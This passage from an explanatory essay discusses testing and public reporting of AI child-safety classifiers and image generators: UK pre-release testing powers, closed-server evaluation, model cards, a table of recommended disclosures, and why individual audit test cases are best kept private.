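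Testing will also be voluntary under this power. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a children's charity, wants it to be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. She has a point, because the developers with the weakest safeguards have the least reason to apply. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names both AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. A developer that tests its own generator can find and fix faults, but outsiders would have to take its word for the results.

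In *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) propose another way to test classifiers. A trusted organisation such as NCMEC would keep a set of verified material on a closed server. Developers would submit their software, and the organisation would run it and return the results in a standard format without letting anyone see the images. This would allow fair comparisons between products, but it can't replace authorised testing of image generators, because a fixed set of old images doesn't show what a generator would produce.

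### What a public report should contain

Companies currently publish much less than this. In *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), a progress report from Thorn, eleven AI companies described their own child-safety work or linked to accounts of it, and Thorn did not audit any of it. Mistral AI chose not to disclose how well its classifiers performed. Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, reported around 95% accuracy for its tools that detect sexual content. It said its age-estimation tools generally did worse, but didn't say how much worse in that account.

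François and colleagues want every child-safety classifier to have a model card, a short public document on what a model is for, how well it performs and where it fails. The card would include error rates for AI-generated images and for different ages, genders, skin tones and regions. Buyers also need to know how the product works. Some classifiers are trained on confirmed abuse material, while others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator and so inherit all the age estimator's mistakes. François and colleagues say buyers typically can't find out which kind they are getting.

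OpenAI's classifier card, published seven months after their article, meets several of these requests, including the breakdown that revealed a large gap between racial groups. For judgements about synthetic people, a useful report would also need to cover the choices that stand in for a true age:

| What to publish | What readers can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Who the viewers were, how many saw each portrait and what they were asked | Whether the reference suits their own users and laws |
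| The share of viewers that makes a figure count as a child, and the threshold | How cautious the company has chosen to be |
| False-adult and false-child rates by apparent age and group, with sample sizes | Where to add human review |
| Scores compared with the panel's answers | Whether a score of 1% means 1% |
| The share of pictures for which the software gave no estimate | How much the error rates leave out |
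| How often equivalent requests led to different verdicts | Whether a single test result can be trusted |
| The version and date of the software | When the results are out of date |

The usual objection is that abusers would read the report too. François and colleagues reply that security experts have largely stopped relying on secrecy, since attackers find weaknesses anyway, and that a system should have several layers of protection so that one weakness can't defeat it. The comparison with computer security is only partly convincing. A company can often repair a software bug within days and then disclose it, but a classifier's weakness on one group of children may take months of retraining to correct, and the published figure will remain accurate until then.

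Even so, the figures probably help defenders more than abusers. A platform that knows its classifier is weak on some images can immediately send more of them to human reviewers, while an abuser learns only that the odds are better for a broad category of images. Some evidence also suggests that disclosure leads to fixes. Rodriguez and colleagues point to other areas of image recognition, where greater transparency reduced racial bias.

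The objection is much stronger against publishing individual test cases. Someone could use a list of portraits and their verdicts to work out what changes the software's answer, and a developer could train its software on the same portraits to get an excellent score in the next audit. The auditor should keep the portraits, requests and individual verdicts private and replace some of the portraits each year. If the auditor finds a specific way around a safeguard, it should tell the company first and allow a fixed period for repair before publishing even a general description.
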